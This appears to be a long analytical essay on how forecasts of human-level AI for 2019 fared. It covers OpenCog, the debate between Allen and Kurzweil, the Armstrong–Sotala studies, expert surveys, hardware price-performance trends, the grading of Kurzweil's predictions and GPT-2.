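The detailed plan ended with characters for computer games, and the developers allowed six to nine years to get from there to human-level AI. They were confident because they thought they already had the main ideas. One developer argued at the time that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and, with adequate funding, was unlikely to take more than about 20 years. The full 20 years would have moved human-level AI to about 2031. OpenCog's *CogPrime Overview*, a description of the full design, more cautiously calls human-level intelligence "plausible" once the developers have implemented, tuned and tested everything.

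The developers could give reasons why each part should work, but they couldn't test their main assumption, that the parts would be much more capable together, until they had connected them. In *From here to AGI* (2014), Goertzel and Yu still described complex architectures of this type as "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

### Why OpenCog fell short

Matt Mahoney, who followed the project from outside, reviewed its history in January 2019. He credited the developers with rapid early progress on chatbots, virtual worlds for training and some robotics. After that, he thought, each major component had run into difficulties:

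- DeSTIN could recognise handwritten digits, but neither it nor MOSES ever ran on computers powerful enough for more than toy problems.
- RelEx relied on rules that people had written. It was brittle, had trouble with ambiguous sentences, and had no effective way to learn from ordinary text.
- The AtomSpace worked poorly when spread over many computers, and the developers never brought the whole system together around it or filled it with knowledge.

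Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, replied that he and Mahoney seemed to think alike. Vepstas had compared the field to astronomy, in which anyone can enjoy binoculars but important discoveries take an instrument like the Hubble telescope.

Goertzel answered Mahoney in February 2019. He admitted that he had raised less money and made slower progress than he had hoped, but he still considered the architecture sound. He pointed out that the inventors of neural networks had also lacked funding in the 1960s and 1970s, and that success came once money and suitable hardware were available. In 2020 he again blamed a lack of funding and argued that scaling up existing methods would not produce human-level AI.

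The evidence on funding is mixed. In 2011 OpenCog's developers wrote that they had enough money to reach most of their milestones for the next two years. The exceptions were mainly in vision and language, for which they hoped to raise money to hire staff. A grant from the Hong Kong government paid for a team to work on game characters, but many other contributors had to fit OpenCog around loosely related contracts. Large sums came only in December 2017, when Goertzel's company SingularityNET raised $36 million by selling digital tokens. "I have finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions," he wrote in *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*. In an interview with Creative Destruction Lab the next year, he said the money was paying for AI research, improvements to a robot called Sophia, and the first versions of SingularityNET's platform, an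 online marketplace for AI programs.

OpenCog therefore never had steady funding for the whole design, and Goertzel's explanation is partly right. It fits DeSTIN and MOSES best, since money buys faster computers. It is less convincing for language, because the developers could have hired more people to write rules for RelEx, but the program would still have needed a way to learn from text. The comparison with neural networks gives the explanation little support, because it shows only that a neglected idea can succeed later, and many never do.

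Mahoney and Goertzel also disagreed about where a machine would get its knowledge. Mahoney thought human-level AI needed hardware, software and knowledge, and that Moore's law applied only to the hardware. He wrote that programmers still produced ten lines of code a day, as they had in 1950, and that a person can pass on knowledge at only about 150 words a minute. His programming figure conflicts with Kurzweil's estimate that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, though a line of code in a modern language often does more than a line did in 1950. Goertzel replied that face recognition systems had learned from huge numbers of photographs at once. Like Kurzweil, he expected machines to learn by reading the web once they understood language well enough.

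### Copying and designing

Blue Brain's modellers hoped to rely on measurements instead of a theory of how the brain thinks, but without a theory they had trouble deciding what to measure. OpenCog's developers could ignore most facts about neurons, but they needed a correct theory of how reasoning, learning, vision and language combine to produce general intelligence. Both groups believed they already had the essential part, Blue Brain in its equations for neurons and OpenCog in the design of its programs, and treated the rest as a long engineering project.

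Neither group finished its project, so we can't tell whether a complete copy of a human brain or a complete version of OpenCog would have been intelligent. Goertzel can still say that his design was never fairly tested. Frégnac quotes Markram saying that if a simulation fails, we can at least conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough". That is a modest result for a project of this size, because the modellers still wouldn't know what to add.

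The failures are stronger evidence about schedules. The Human Brain Project had hundreds of millions of euros and OpenCog had very little, yet researchers in both discovered much of the necessary work only after naming a date. This supports Lanier's and McCarthy's doubts about predicting software. It doesn't show that every other approach would take as long. Neither project had seriously tried training ever larger neural networks on ever more data, an approach Goertzel dismissed in 2020.

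## 2011 to 2018: how analysts and surveys judged near-term dates

While Markram and OpenCog's developers worked to their schedules, others asked whether anyone could set such dates. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that science does not advance on a timetable. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined old AI forecasts and found that their record was poor. Other researchers asked AI experts for their own dates. Few of these people discussed 2019, so we have to work out what their findings imply for it.

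### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. By the singularity they meant the point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can foresee what comes next. Kurzweil expected it in about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
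2. Researchers can get this software by understanding the brain, by duplicating it, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. To understand the brain by 2045, neuroscientists would have to speed up enormously, because they have barely begun to explain how people think.
4. To duplicate a brain, modellers need to know how its parts behave as well as where they are, and this knowledge is not growing exponentially.
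5. AI researchers who start from scratch are far from their goal, and their progress isn't exponential either.

Allen and Greaves thought that a "complexity brake" slows science down, whereas Kurzweil expected progress to keep speeding up. In their view, the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more" (reprinted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011) and that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted" (*Existential risk from AI*). One of their examples was the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use. They also thought a wiring diagram of the brain would not be enough, because nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy alone (Big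 Think, *Reaching the Singularity*).

Suppose scientists' tools double in power every year, but such a brake makes each new level of detail in the brain take twice as much work to understand as the last. The scientists would then finish one level a year, without speeding up. Whether they finished by 2045 would depend on how many levels were left, and Allen and Greaves had no estimate of that. AI Impacts similarly objected that without measures of progress in brain science and AI, we can't tell whether slow progress will be too slow for a particular date.

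Many AI researchers were also pessimistic about understanding the brain. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, about when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 respondents, 25 said within 25 years or that we already did, while 45 said in a hundred years or more, or never. These are only opinions, and most of the respondents were not neuroscientists.

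Allen and Greaves's argument needs much less support against 2019 than against 2045, because only eight years were left and Kurzweil himself did not expect detailed models of all the brain's regions until about 2030. The argument is weaker against OpenCog, whose developers planned to build from scratch. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software". But engineers often build things that work before anybody can explain them, and a learning system may find a solution that its designers don't understand. Allen and Greaves needed evidence about AI research to rule out such a system, and they offered little beyond the observation that the field was far from its goal.

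### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had cited only his 2001 essay. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints several of his arguments. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and Kurzweil responded by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. The behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single particle. He argued that the overall trend in price-performance is likewise remarkably regular, even though nobody can predict the course of a single technology project.

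The comparison works for computer prices because thousands of engineers each make small improvements, and their successes and failures average out. It works less well for software if human-level AI depends on a few big ideas, because a forecaster can't average over discoveries that each happen only once.

Kurzweil also disputed the claim that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He repeated his argument against Lanier that the genome is far too small to hold so much detail, and said that the same patterns recur throughout the brain. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognition mechanisms, and pointed to the repeated patterns in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The blogger, who sided with Allen, warned him not to confuse the cerebellum's complexity with that of the cerebrum, the much larger part of the brain that includes the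 cortex.

The size of the genome limits how much information the brain's inherited design can contain, but it doesn't determine how long scientists will need to work out that design, since Kurzweil conceded that the translation from genome to brain is not straightforward. He also conceded that experience adds a great deal of information. An adult brain could therefore have unique circuits, as Allen and Greaves thought, and still come from a short and repetitive design. Kurzweil replied that AI systems can learn from experience too.

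He wanted engineers to study types of neurons and the connections between modules, then apply the methods they found to their own designs. He denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what its parts do, which is close to what Markram was attempting.

On software, Kurzweil cited a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. It described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms about 43,000 times faster. The speed of the algorithms had therefore doubled about once a year, whereas Kurzweil had once estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years.

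Kurzweil's example refutes the general claim that software does not improve exponentially. But in 1988 mathematicians already had a method that would eventually solve the planning problem, so they could measure how much faster each new method was. In 2011 nobody had even a slow method for human-level AI, and how quickly people can improve a working program doesn't show how quickly they can find the first one.

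### The record of dated forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that people know how to do, such as making a video game, and managers can usually estimate how long it will take. Insight is a new idea, and nobody can schedule it. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. In 2012 nobody had a sound way to predict when someone would prove it.

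Armstrong and Sotala classed forecasts of AI based on Moore's law as pure grind. Such a forecast works only if the forecaster can show that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't show this. They cited Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example, which was a little unfair because he had given separate, though weak, reasons for expecting the software. They also thought that supporters of brain simulation had argued convincingly that their route needed only grind. Blue Brain's modellers later had trouble deciding which details of the brain mattered, so even that route seems to need some insight.

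The two authors then looked at how well forecasters had done. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the answer of the median expert in a group.

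Some of these conversions were rough. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that the method can date a prediction of "in about 100 years" fifty years later than one of "within about 100 years", although the two probably mean nearly the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that:

- The dates disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common.
- Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of 33 (39 percent) by non-experts.
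- The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern.
- Forecasters did not tend to put AI just before their own deaths, as a popular theory claimed. Only 12 of 55 chose a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

They had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such correction and may never make a second forecast.

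The pattern in the failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only the mistakes of people who chose early dates. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast for an earlier year had failed, while forecasts for later years could not yet be tested. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would take 200 years may have been just as wrong.

Kurzweil and Bostrom calculated their hardware dates from a trend in computer speed, and those dates also fell about twenty years ahead. The cluster around twenty years therefore doesn't by itself show that a date is a guess. OpenCog's developers estimated that human-level AI would take eight to ten years, a more optimistic forecast than most in the collection.

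### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, only one for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning that somebody trusted an expert's intuition, their own or another person's, without giving further reasons. This label applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts. AI researchers who supported their dates with arguments were therefore counted as non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups.

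When Grace told them, Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers trying to build AGI now appear to have given much earlier dates than other AI researchers, and outsiders the latest, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. It is hard to say whether the AGI researchers knew more or whether optimists were more likely to choose that work. According to Armstrong, every group except "others" still tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

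Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction but argued that the main conclusion still held, because experts disagreed widely, many past forecasts had failed, and psychologists' findings suggested that nobody could become good at making such forecasts. He was right that none of these reasons depends on the faulty column. In 2017 MIRI added a warning about the error to the paper.

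AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, surveys counted as single forecasts, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and by adding some missing forecasts. This left 65 of the original 95. Armstrong's median date stayed at 2030. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date by which human-level AI was expected to be more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, both well after 2019.

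### Famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated the mistake about experts, which nobody had noticed yet. Most of their paper consists of case studies, including one on the proposal that McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955 for a summer of research at Dartmouth. The four thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. They were as expert as anyone could be, and their plan was careful and well divided into parts, but the problems turned out to be far harder than they had supposed.

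In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, compared AI research to alchemy. He predicted that its optimism would fade because computers could not cope with ambiguous language or use context as people do. Armstrong and colleagues judged him largely right, and often for the right reasons. But he was too pessimistic in concluding that researchers could make no direct progress towards intelligent machines with digital computers. By 2014 such computers could beat everyone at chess, win at Jeopardy and translate most passages understandably.

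Armstrong and colleagues also tested Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, which they divided into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 42 percent of the predictions true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by this result because many of the statements were specific, but less impressed by reviews Kurzweil had commissioned, which scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. They advised readers to trust his model of computer progress more than his judgement, since he did not seem to learn from his mistakes.

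### What the surveys implied for 2019

People with surprising views may be keener than others to publish a date. Surveys reduce this bias by asking people who might otherwise have said nothing. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the survey dates were often later, by roughly ten years.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. Most were doing AI research, and all had thought about AGI before. The researchers asked them when a machine would pass the Turing test. When some asked which version of the test to assume, the researchers suggested an hour-long conversation instead of a five-minute one. The median answers were 2020 for a 10 percent chance and 2040 for a 50 percent chance, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

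Ben Goertzel helped run this survey two years before his project, OpenCog, scheduled human-level AI for 2019 to 2021. Even at a conference for people who wanted to build AGI, the typical respondent saw only about a one in ten chance of human-level AI by the date OpenCog later set. Most also doubted that $100 billion in funding would bring it more than a few years closer, because many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. This makes it harder to blame OpenCog's delay on a lack of funding alone.

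Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) surveyed 35 people at another conference for *Machine Intelligence Survey* and got later dates. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence and 2050 for a 50 percent chance.

Müller and Bostrom polled 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance and 2040 for a 50 percent chance. One group was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The 29 who replied gave medians of 2024 and 2050.

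Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents which approaches might contribute most, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, ahead of neural networks (40 percent), faster hardware (37 percent) and large datasets (36 percent). About a third expected a contribution from methods still unknown. The respondents leaned slightly towards Allen and Greaves's view that AI needed a better theory of the mind.

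Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of 1,634 people replied. They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). The combined forecast gave this a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061.

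None of the four surveys asked about 2019 directly, but we can estimate an answer by assuming that the probability rises evenly from zero in the survey year until it reaches 10 percent. For Müller and Bostrom's respondents, this gives about 7 percent by 2019, roughly six years into the nine-year span from 2013 to 2022. The last column of the table applies the same method to each survey.

| Survey | Replies | Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | Rough chance by 2019 |
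|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 9% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Does most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 7% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Does every task better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | 3% |

These figures are probably a little high, because someone who sees no sign of human-level AI when surveyed will put more of the 10 percent late in the period than early. The 2016 figure is lowest partly because its milestone is the hardest and partly because only three years remained.

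The respondents thought human-level AI by 2019 was unlikely but not absurd. They had the same weaknesses as other forecasters, though, and the wording of a question could change their answers by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the 50 percent date moved from 45 years ahead to 122. A machine that can do every task more cheaply than a person can also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

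### Confident late dates

If the record shows that nobody can reliably predict when human-level AI will arrive, it counts against people who are sure it is far away as well as those who are sure it is near. At the Dartmouth conference in 2006, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another 50 said it would never happen. In 2017 IEEE Spectrum asked well-known researchers when computers would be as capable as the brain. Rodney Brooks said that machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people were "well over 100 years" away. Hanson expected to wait two to four centuries unless somebody managed to copy brains. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it could be 20 to 50 years before machines could read and reason about new situations as fluently as people.

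None of the skeptics had more feedback on near-term dates than the optimists did. Brooks could point to the difficulty of the problem, but so could the people who doubted Dreyfus's critics in 1965, and a problem's difficulty doesn't show how long it will take to solve. Bostrom, writing more carefully in the same magazine, found human-level AI within a few decades credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.

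Greater uncertainty can make an early date more likely. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 spreads the probability of human-level AI in a bell curve around 2040. With a standard deviation of ten years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2030 and 2050, the chance of AI by 2019 is between 1 and 2 percent. Armstrong and colleagues found a standard deviation of 26 years among published forecasts. With that figure, the chance of AI by 2019 rises to about 8 percent, and the chance that it arrives after 2080 rises from almost nothing to about 7 percent. A forecaster who takes the poor record of past forecasts seriously should give more weight to very early and very late dates, and less to those near the central estimate.

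Later surveys gave earlier dates for human-level AI. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers again in 2019 and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). AI Impacts lists that survey's 50 percent date as 2059, close to the 2061 given in 2016. A 2022 survey gave 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 1,714 people answered, the 50 percent date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The date for a 10 percent chance moved from 2029 to 2027. Even so, the 2023 survey's 50 percent date was 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala had found most common among forecasters since 1950.

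## 2019: what the forecasts got right and wrong

Bostrom's forecast for supercomputers came true in 2018. Kurzweil's forecast for affordable computers was wrong by a wide margin, as were many of his other predictions for 2019. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2019, and OpenCog and Blue Brain had both missed their target dates.

### Supercomputers

Bostrom expected the best supercomputer to reach 100 billion MIPS, or 10¹⁷ operations per second, before 2019, and one did so with six months to spare. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018), a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, at 122.3 petaflops. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, so Summit was 22 percent above Bostrom's target. ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018) reported that the previous leader, China's Sunway TaihuLight, had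 held first place for two years at 93 petaflops.

TOP500 measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations, and no machine reaches its theoretical peak speed on that test. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New DOE System Named No. 1 on Latest TOP500 List* gives Summit's theoretical peak as 200 petaflops. TaihuLight's was about 125 petaflops, so the world passed Bostrom's target by theoretical peak in 2016, and his forecast holds on either measure.

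Two of his assumptions were wrong, but the errors cancelled out. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached little more than a quarter of the speed he had expected. But the fastest supercomputer's speed then rose more than 400-fold by 2018, doubling about every eighteen months instead of every two years, as he had assumed.

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil also predicted that supercomputers would match his figure for the brain, 20 petaflops, by 2009. The machine he later cited for that period, IBM's RoadRunner, ran at a little over one petaflop. IBM's Sequoia, with a theoretical peak of 20 petaflops, began operating in 2012, about three years after the forecast date.

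Bostrom's target had no price limit. Summit contained more than 26,000 graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. No ordinary research group could buy such a machine, and Bostrom had allowed a few more years for AI researchers to get access to one.

### What $1,000 bought

Kurzweil's forecast was about an affordable machine, priced at either $4,000 or $1,000 in 1999 dollars. US consumer prices rose about 53 percent between 1999 and 2019, so these prices are equal to about $6,100 and $1,530 in 2019 dollars.

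AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reports that the lowest price its researchers could find for graphics cards was 3 cents per billion single-precision (32-bit) operations per second. The price dated from 2017, and they found nothing cheaper by early 2020, even after offering a $20 reward on Facebook. At that price, $1,000 bought about 33 trillion operations per second.

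Neural networks also work with less precise numbers, so manufacturers began to sell cards with circuits for 16-bit (half-precision) numbers. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti in 2018 at a list price of $999. Its tensor cores, circuits that only multiply numbers and add the results, could perform up to about 108 trillion half-precision operations per second.

The table compares these speeds with the two estimates of what the brain computes, after adjusting for inflation.

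| Budget (1999 dollars) | Number format | Operations per second in 2019 | Multiple of Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Shortfall against Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32-bit | 5.1 × 10¹³ | 0.5 | 390 times |
| $1,000 | 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 | 120 times |
| $4,000 | 32-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 | 100 times |
| $4,000 | 16-bit | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 | 30 times |

Even these figures understate how far hardware fell short of Kurzweil's forecast, because they leave out the cost of the rest of the computer and use theoretical peak speeds. AI Impacts quotes an engineer who knew of nobody who had come close to the 120 trillion operations per second Nvidia claimed for an earlier chip with tensor cores. Manufacturers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Kurzweil counted the pair as one connection calculation, so every shortfall in the last column doubles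 if we count his way.

Kurzweil can't object to the use of peak speeds, because he relied on them himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marked as correct his forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. His evidence was a graphics card that cost $500 and had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion calculations per second, plus about $500 for the rest of the computer.

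Moravec's forecast was much closer. He expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s, and $1,000 in 2019 bought 5 × 10¹³ in single precision and more than 10¹⁴ in half precision. Kurzweil's 2001 formula was also closer than the forecast in his book. It gave 5.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2019, eleven times too high in single precision and about three times too high in half precision.

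### Why prices fell more slowly

Kurzweil's date depended on price-performance doubling every year, and progress was roughly on schedule until 2009. He had projected that $1,000 would buy 4 trillion connection calculations per second that year. The graphics cards he cited in 2010 delivered 1 to 4 trillion operations per second per $1,000 spent on cards. Ten more doublings would have multiplied this about a thousandfold by 2019. The actual increase was 8 to 33 times, so most of his error arose after 2009.

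Researchers disagree about the exact rate, partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's assumption in 1999 | 1 year |
| Computing per dollar over the 25 years to 2017 (AI Impacts) | 1.2 years |
| Half-precision multiply-and-add on graphics cards (AI Impacts) | 1.5 years |
| All graphics cards, 2006 to 2021 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 years |
| Half precision, 2015 to 2020 (AI Impacts) | 3 years |
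| Single precision, 2011 to 2020 (AI Impacts) | 5 years |

The long-run rate, a tenfold gain about every four years, comes from an earlier page by AI Impacts. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives the rate for all graphics cards, based on 470 models, while AI Impacts followed only the cheapest cards on sale at any time. AI Impacts noticed that cryptocurrency miners had pushed up prices in 2017, but the trend for single precision was almost the same without the years after 2016, so the miners explain little of the slowdown.

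A better explanation is that one of Kurzweil's two trends ended. Chips kept gaining transistors, but their speed stopped doubling every two years. Until about 2005, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed (the number of steps a chip takes each second) without overheating the chip. After that, power use per transistor no longer fell fast enough to allow this.

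Nvidia's cards show the effect. The GTX 280 of 2008, one of the cards Kurzweil cited, had 1.4 billion transistors and ran its processing units at about 1.3 billion cycles per second. Ten years later, the RTX 2080 Ti had 18.6 billion transistors and ran at about 1.5 billion cycles per second. The number of transistors rose 13-fold and the clock speed by less than a fifth, while under Kurzweil's rule both should have risen 32-fold.

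He had expected a new technology to take over when silicon chips reached their limits. In his chapter on 2019, three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes are a common form of circuitry. Manufacturers were still making processors from silicon that year.

The specialised neural computer did arrive, in the form of tensor cores, but the gain was much smaller than Kurzweil had hoped. He had claimed that specialised hardware would give a factor of at least 100. AI Impacts found that some cards with tensor cores gave about three times as much half-precision multiply-and-add per dollar as earlier cards. This was partly because the cards also had to draw graphics and do other kinds of arithmetic, which took up space on the chip.

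At Epoch AI's doubling time, a hundredfold gap would take another sixteen years to close, so a $4,000 computer would match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, in single precision, in about 2035.

### The other statements about 2019

Kurzweil's chapter on 2019 covers much more than computers. In the spring of 2020 Armstrong, who had earlier tested the forecasts for 2009, divided the chapter into 105 statements and asked for volunteers to judge them. Of the 46 who signed up, 34 returned answers and 24 judged every statement. The volunteers received the statements in random order and marked each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Armstrong told them to disregard how bold or trivial a statement was, and to judge each one as of 2019, ignoring changes brought by the Covid pandemic.

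Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 12 percent of the statements true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide on 10 percent. The next table compares these figures with the 2009 results, including those from a second group of volunteers described in Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

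| Year forecast | Assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | First group | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten, as one would expect. The size of the drop depends on which of two groups' assessments of the 2009 predictions is used. The share of predictions judged true for 2019 was 6 percentage points lower than the harsher group's figure for 2009 and 18 points lower than the other group's.

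The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all of which they called false. These described convincing virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and booths that reproduced the sense of touch. The volunteers gave the highest accuracy score to the statement that an underclass would still exist, and the next highest to the forecast that people would use near-unbreakable encryption but still worry about privacy.

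Only some of the 105 statements concern AI and the computing power behind it. Compared with the state of technology in 2019, the main ones fared as follows:

| Statement about 2019 | What existed |
|---|---|
| A $4,000 computer matches the brain | A machine 30 to 100 times too slow |
| Computers reportedly pass the Turing test, but not a valid version | Such reports, as with Eugene Goostman in 2014, and no valid pass |
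| Good speech-to-speech translation is routinely available for common languages | Free phone apps that did this, with mistakes |
| Nearly all transactions involve a simulated person | Voice assistants for simple requests |
| Reliable household robots are everywhere | Robot vacuum cleaners, but none for general housework |
| Automated driving systems cover nearly all roads | Small trials, such as Waymo's taxi service near Phoenix |
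| Simulated teachers handle most learning | Human teachers almost everywhere |

The Turing test statement came true because it was cautious, and the translation statement is more impressive. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought that translation and speech recognition had become good enough only in the previous few years, and that nobody could have predicted this in 1999 from the methods then in use. The reader's impression was that Kurzweil had overestimated progress in hardware and biology and had done much better on software, which is the opposite of what his critics expected. The table supports the claim about software only for language, because the cars, robots and teachers he predicted also needed better software and did not arrive.

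### Disputes over the scoring

The percentages depend a good deal on how people read Kurzweil's sentences, because a charitable reader will call a vague statement roughly true when a strict reader calls it false. One reader of Armstrong's results objected that one statement, that scientists now fully recognise the brain's many specialised regions, was an obvious fact and not a prediction. Scientists had known this long before 1999, and the statement drew more "cannot decide" answers than any other. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was rarely a problem.

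Armstrong's volunteers were also not a random sample, since most were readers of LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI. Some may not have known about the newest products. A commenter on the 2009 results pointed out that Kurzweil's forecasts were not independent of one another. For example, the five unanimous failures all reflect the same disappointment, virtual reality. For both reasons, the 24 percent is better read as a rough grade than as a measurement.

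Some forecasts failed because people did not want the technology, even though it worked. Kurzweil wrote that most meetings would not require people to be in the same place. Video calls made that possible well before 2019, but most people still met in person until the pandemic stopped them in early 2020.

Kurzweil grades himself more generously. In his 2010 review of 147 statements about 2009, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" statements, such as his forecast of 20-petaflop supercomputers, were ones he thought would probably come true within a year or two. He argued that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, so a delay of a few years did not vindicate them. If a machine passed the Turing test in 2033, he wrote, Kapor would win their bet but his own vision would still be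 essentially correct.

This is a fair answer to people who think machines will never pass, but a poor defence for someone who claims to be good at timing. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that many futurists lacked a good method for predicting when things would happen, so he had studied technology trends. He repeated his score of 86 percent and named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

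In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie objected that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to disprove. Kurzweil had defended his statement that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, but Rennie cited a market survey that expected them to make up only about 6 percent of non-memory chips by 2015. Kurzweil also counted "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by including music players and cameras. The claim about a $4,000 computer can't be defended this way, because it specifies a price and a speed, and it was off by far more than a year or two.

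### What AI could do in 2019

The best AI systems of 2019 were very good at particular tasks, and one of them showed some ability at many tasks without special training for each.

That system was GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. OpenAI trained a neural network with 1.5 billion adjustable values only to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. The trained network could continue a news story for several paragraphs. It could also summarise, translate and answer questions, though often badly, and it got 4.1 percent right on one set of factual questions. OpenAI noted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

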